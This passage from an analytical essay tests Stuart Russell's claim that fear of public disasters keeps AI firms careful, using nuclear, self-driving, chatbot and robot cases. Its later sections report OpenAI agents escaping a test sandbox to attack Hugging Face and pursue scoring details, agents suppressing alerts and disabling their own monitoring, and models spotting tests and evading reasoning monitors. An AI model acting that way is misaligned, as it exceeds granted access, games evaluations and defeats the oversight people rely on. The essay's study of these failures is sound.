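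These increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute ones, and Llama's news posts were an exception, becoming more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The bigger limitation is that the simulated shoppers never received the watch case, so they could not return it or leave a bad review. The experiment therefore leaves out the part of the market that is supposed to punish dishonesty. It is better evidence about political messages and viral posts, whose readers may never learn that the content was false.

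Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, though not for an immediate slowdown. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These leaders have a great deal of influence over how carefully their own companies proceed, but they presumably doubted that one company could slow down alone. A cynic might suspect large firms of wanting rules that keep out smaller ones. Dai had already noted that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly supporting a bigger role for government.

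Firms that agree to slow down together face a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The threat of a lawsuit could discourage even the kind of consortium Russell had in mind. Askell and colleagues argued that firms can agree on a minimum level of safety and compete on everything else. That argument would be harder to make for an agreement to go slower, since customers would have to wait longer for better products.

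### Russell's later position

Russell still believed in 2019 that a disaster could ruin an industry. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on *Human Compatible*, he wrote that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits." He again pointed to nuclear power. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry added capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl.

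The nuclear industry's history is much better evidence of industry-wide punishment than Russell's hypothetical robot that cooks the family cat. But it also suggests that fear of punishment is not enough, since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not prevent Chernobyl in 1986 or Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima is the fairer test of commercial pressure, because Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant with no shareholders. Russell himself cited these disasters in arguing against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the risks of AI.

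By 2023, Russell wanted governments to punish companies whose AI systems broke the rules. He told a Senate hearing that July that companies should have to withdraw such systems, whether they defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons. In September, Fortune (2023) described his proposal that governments around the world set a series of red lines. A forced recall costs a firm sales, much as a customer boycott would, and it can also protect people who are not customers.

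Russell's later statements put most of the blame on competition. In July 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025) quoted him as hoping to reduce the "arms race mentality" among developers. That December, he described a conversation with the head of a big AI company, whom he did not name. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reported that the executive said no company could pull out of the race and only government regulation could stop it. The executive did not expect such regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

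In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said companies on the way to human-level AI should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people, though he admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI. A month later he told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans* (Gairola, 2026) reports him saying that chief executives understood the danger but felt trapped by pressure from investors. Fear of a falling share price was supposed to help make firms careful, but on this account it keeps them racing.

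Russell does not seem to have withdrawn the cat argument. He repeated it in 2019, and his later warnings do not contradict it because they concern systems far more powerful than a kitchen robot. But he no longer relies on it as a reason to expect companies to solve the larger problem in time. In 2015 he thought firms would act before the first disaster because they could foresee how it would hurt them. The executive he spoke to ten years later also foresaw the harm but expected the race to continue until a disaster happened.

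## What happened when AI products failed in public

Russell cited nuclear power as a real-world precedent for a ruined industry and blamed its troubles on "insufficient attention paid to containment risks" at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, this one had a containment building, which held, and very little radiation reached people living nearby.

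Even so, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the accident. But they had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s, because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident made an existing slump worse, so it only partly supports Russell's claim about punishment.

The Three Mile Island accident also shows how a strong incentive to avoid accidents can fail. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months, and cleaning it up took 14 years and about a billion dollars. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made much the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The Ohio reactor had been running at low power and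 wasn't damaged, so the public had no harm to punish.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, partly so that plants would learn from one another's near misses. Its inspectors grade each plant, and chief executives hear in private how their rivals scored. The industry's mutual insurer bases premiums partly on these grades. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO resembles the safety consortium that Russell later recommended.

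American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, which suggests that utilities were running them much better. INPO was only partly responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its managers to change. The commission shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped force out the owner's top executives only after that. Household customers had little influence because most of them had to buy electricity from a local monopoly.

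### Driverless cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

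Uber stopped its tests at once, and Arizona suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash. The company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two employees in each car and Volvo's braking turned back on. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber gave up its driverless car unit in 2020. By then, the pandemic had also greatly reduced its main business.

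The industry's shared reputation suffered some damage. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Toyota briefly paused its own tests. But in December 2018 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, launched a paid ride service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe.

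In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

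General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Cruise had lost a year to the accident while Waymo kept operating, so the accident probably contributed to the decision, but GM might have closed such an expensive business anyway. Passengers had little chance to abandon Cruise, because the state took its cars off the road first.

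Waymo has had an incident somewhat like Russell's example of a robot that cooks a cat. In October 2025, one of its cars ran over KitKat, a popular cat who lived at a corner store in San Francisco. The comparison is loose, since the car presumably failed to predict where KitKat would go, and human drivers kill cats too. Neighbors built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. Despite the terrible headlines, people kept riding in driverless cars, and just over three months later investors put $16 billion into Waymo at a valuation of $126 billion.

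In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had caught several of the cars on its buses' cameras. Passengers may not have noticed, and some would have been glad to save time.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively agreeable. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. Courts and regulators rarely act that quickly, so this is a clear case of public embarrassment forcing a firm to fix a model's behavior.

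The cause of the sycophancy is less encouraging for Russell's argument. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. The company later promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch.

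Customers gave OpenAI conflicting incentives. They rewarded flattery in their own conversations but objected to it in screenshots of other people's. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model's warmth that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. These users were not asking for the more flattering April version that OpenAI had withdrawn, but a firm that listened only to them would have had little reason to make its chatbot less ingratiating.

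### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families followed. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the families accused the service of giving children sexual content or encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence. The company settled five of the cases in early 2026.

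Character.AI added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. Its biggest change came a year after Garcia sued, when it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least in part to scrutiny from regulators. Many teenagers wanted to keep using the product, and their parents, who might have objected, often did not know what was in the chats.

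Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case from a state. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The company was losing far too much money for the lawsuits to be the main explanation, although the bankruptcy at first looks like the corporate collapse that Russell predicted.

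Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes the declaration, drawing on reporting by the news site 404 Media. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company blamed legal costs for part of its trouble but considered the business unsustainable even without them.

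The lawsuits may have done more harm indirectly. Koebler noted that other AI companies also lose money but keep raising more or can draw on advertising profits. Investors may have avoided Character.AI because of the lawsuits, or because they had seen its accounts. The ban on teenagers' chats must also have reduced its use, and perhaps its revenue. The court filings list high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators together, without estimating how much each contributed.

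Most users do not seem to have left. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in a notice filed two days after the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The service will probably outlast the company. In December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promised existing users they would keep their characters and chat histories, but accounts of users under 18 will not go to the new owner.

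Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, returned to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back, licensed Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors. Google later joined the settlement with the families, but many of the people who had gained most from Character.AI's growth had already taken their money out.

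### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face thought the agents were after the test answers and said the agents had gained access to five customer datasets. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

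OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It said its own customer data and services were not affected, and promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. California did not announce an investigation until September and sued in November, so the state's case cannot have prompted those first changes. OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act. Its reputation was at risk, lawsuits were likely, and its agents had also compromised part of its own research systems.

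OpenAI's customers do not seem to have punished it for the break-in that summer. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that revenue grew by about 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, which included the break-in and the two months after it. The popular GPT-6 came out in September and may have hidden some losses, but if many customers left over the attack, new business more than replaced them.

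Growth then stopped. At the end of November OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's hopes. Insiders mostly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but that can't be the whole explanation, because revenue had already been flat for weeks when OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) also pointed to competition from Anthropic and Google, and quoted an early tester who found the new model almost unusable for really complex work. Some companies may have moved their business because of the break-in, but we can't tell from the revenue figures. The figures fit better with the explanation that customers care a great deal about whether a model does their own work well.

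Customers who wanted a safer supplier would have had trouble finding one. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes from test environments and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's spokesperson complained in reply to California that the state had singled out one company for a problem every major lab had found.

Customers also knew about only some of the incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's further claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. If the allegations are true, the state struggled to get the information that market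 discipline depends on, even with subpoenas.

The size of the penalty OpenAI could face in the lawsuit depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. California courts can instead count the people a company misled, and a million of them would bring the penalty to $5 billion. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

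Boone (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. These accusations are at least as grave as those against Character.AI. Yet on 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users.

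### Robots in the home

Household robots that can do general chores are too new to have much of a safety record, but a lawsuit against one company gives some idea of the pressures on firms. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for firing him. He claimed he had warned its leaders that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

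Gruendel also said that Figure had shown investors a detailed safety plan and gutted it after they invested. If he is right, the investors cared enough about safety to ask for a plan, which gave the company a reason to write one, but they had no good way to make the company follow it once they had paid. Buyers would have had even less chance of finding out, since the refrigerator was on the company's premises.

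Another firm, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. It told the Wall Street Journal that Neo would not at first handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. That rules out most cooking, including Russell's example of a robot that cooks the family cat. A firm that fears such a headline can avoid it for now by selling a less useful robot, without teaching the robot anything about what a family values. The incentive to teach it those values will come when customers want a robot that can cook.

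### Whether the fixes carry over to stronger systems

GPT-6 Astra never attacked a forbidden target in the test that OpenAI built after the break-in. How well this result predicts its behavior elsewhere depends partly on whether the model can distinguish a test from real work.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, found more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make a good score harder to interpret, though neither proves that the model behaves worse when it detects no oversight.

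Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half its tests, testers will see it overstep 5 percent of the time. If a later version recognizes 90 percent of its tests, they will see it overstep 1 percent of the time. The developer could honestly report a large improvement even though the model's behavior for customers hadn't changed.

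Problems have also appeared outside tests. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled their own monitoring. Boone notes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI published research a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI could at least see these faults and can now try to train them away, but a customer would probably never have seen them.

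In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

If METR is right, several years of commercial pressure and extensive safety work have produced models that are useful and mostly well behaved, but much of their safety still comes from their limited capabilities. Developers are working hard to remove those limits because customers pay for capability. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect the danger if it grew.
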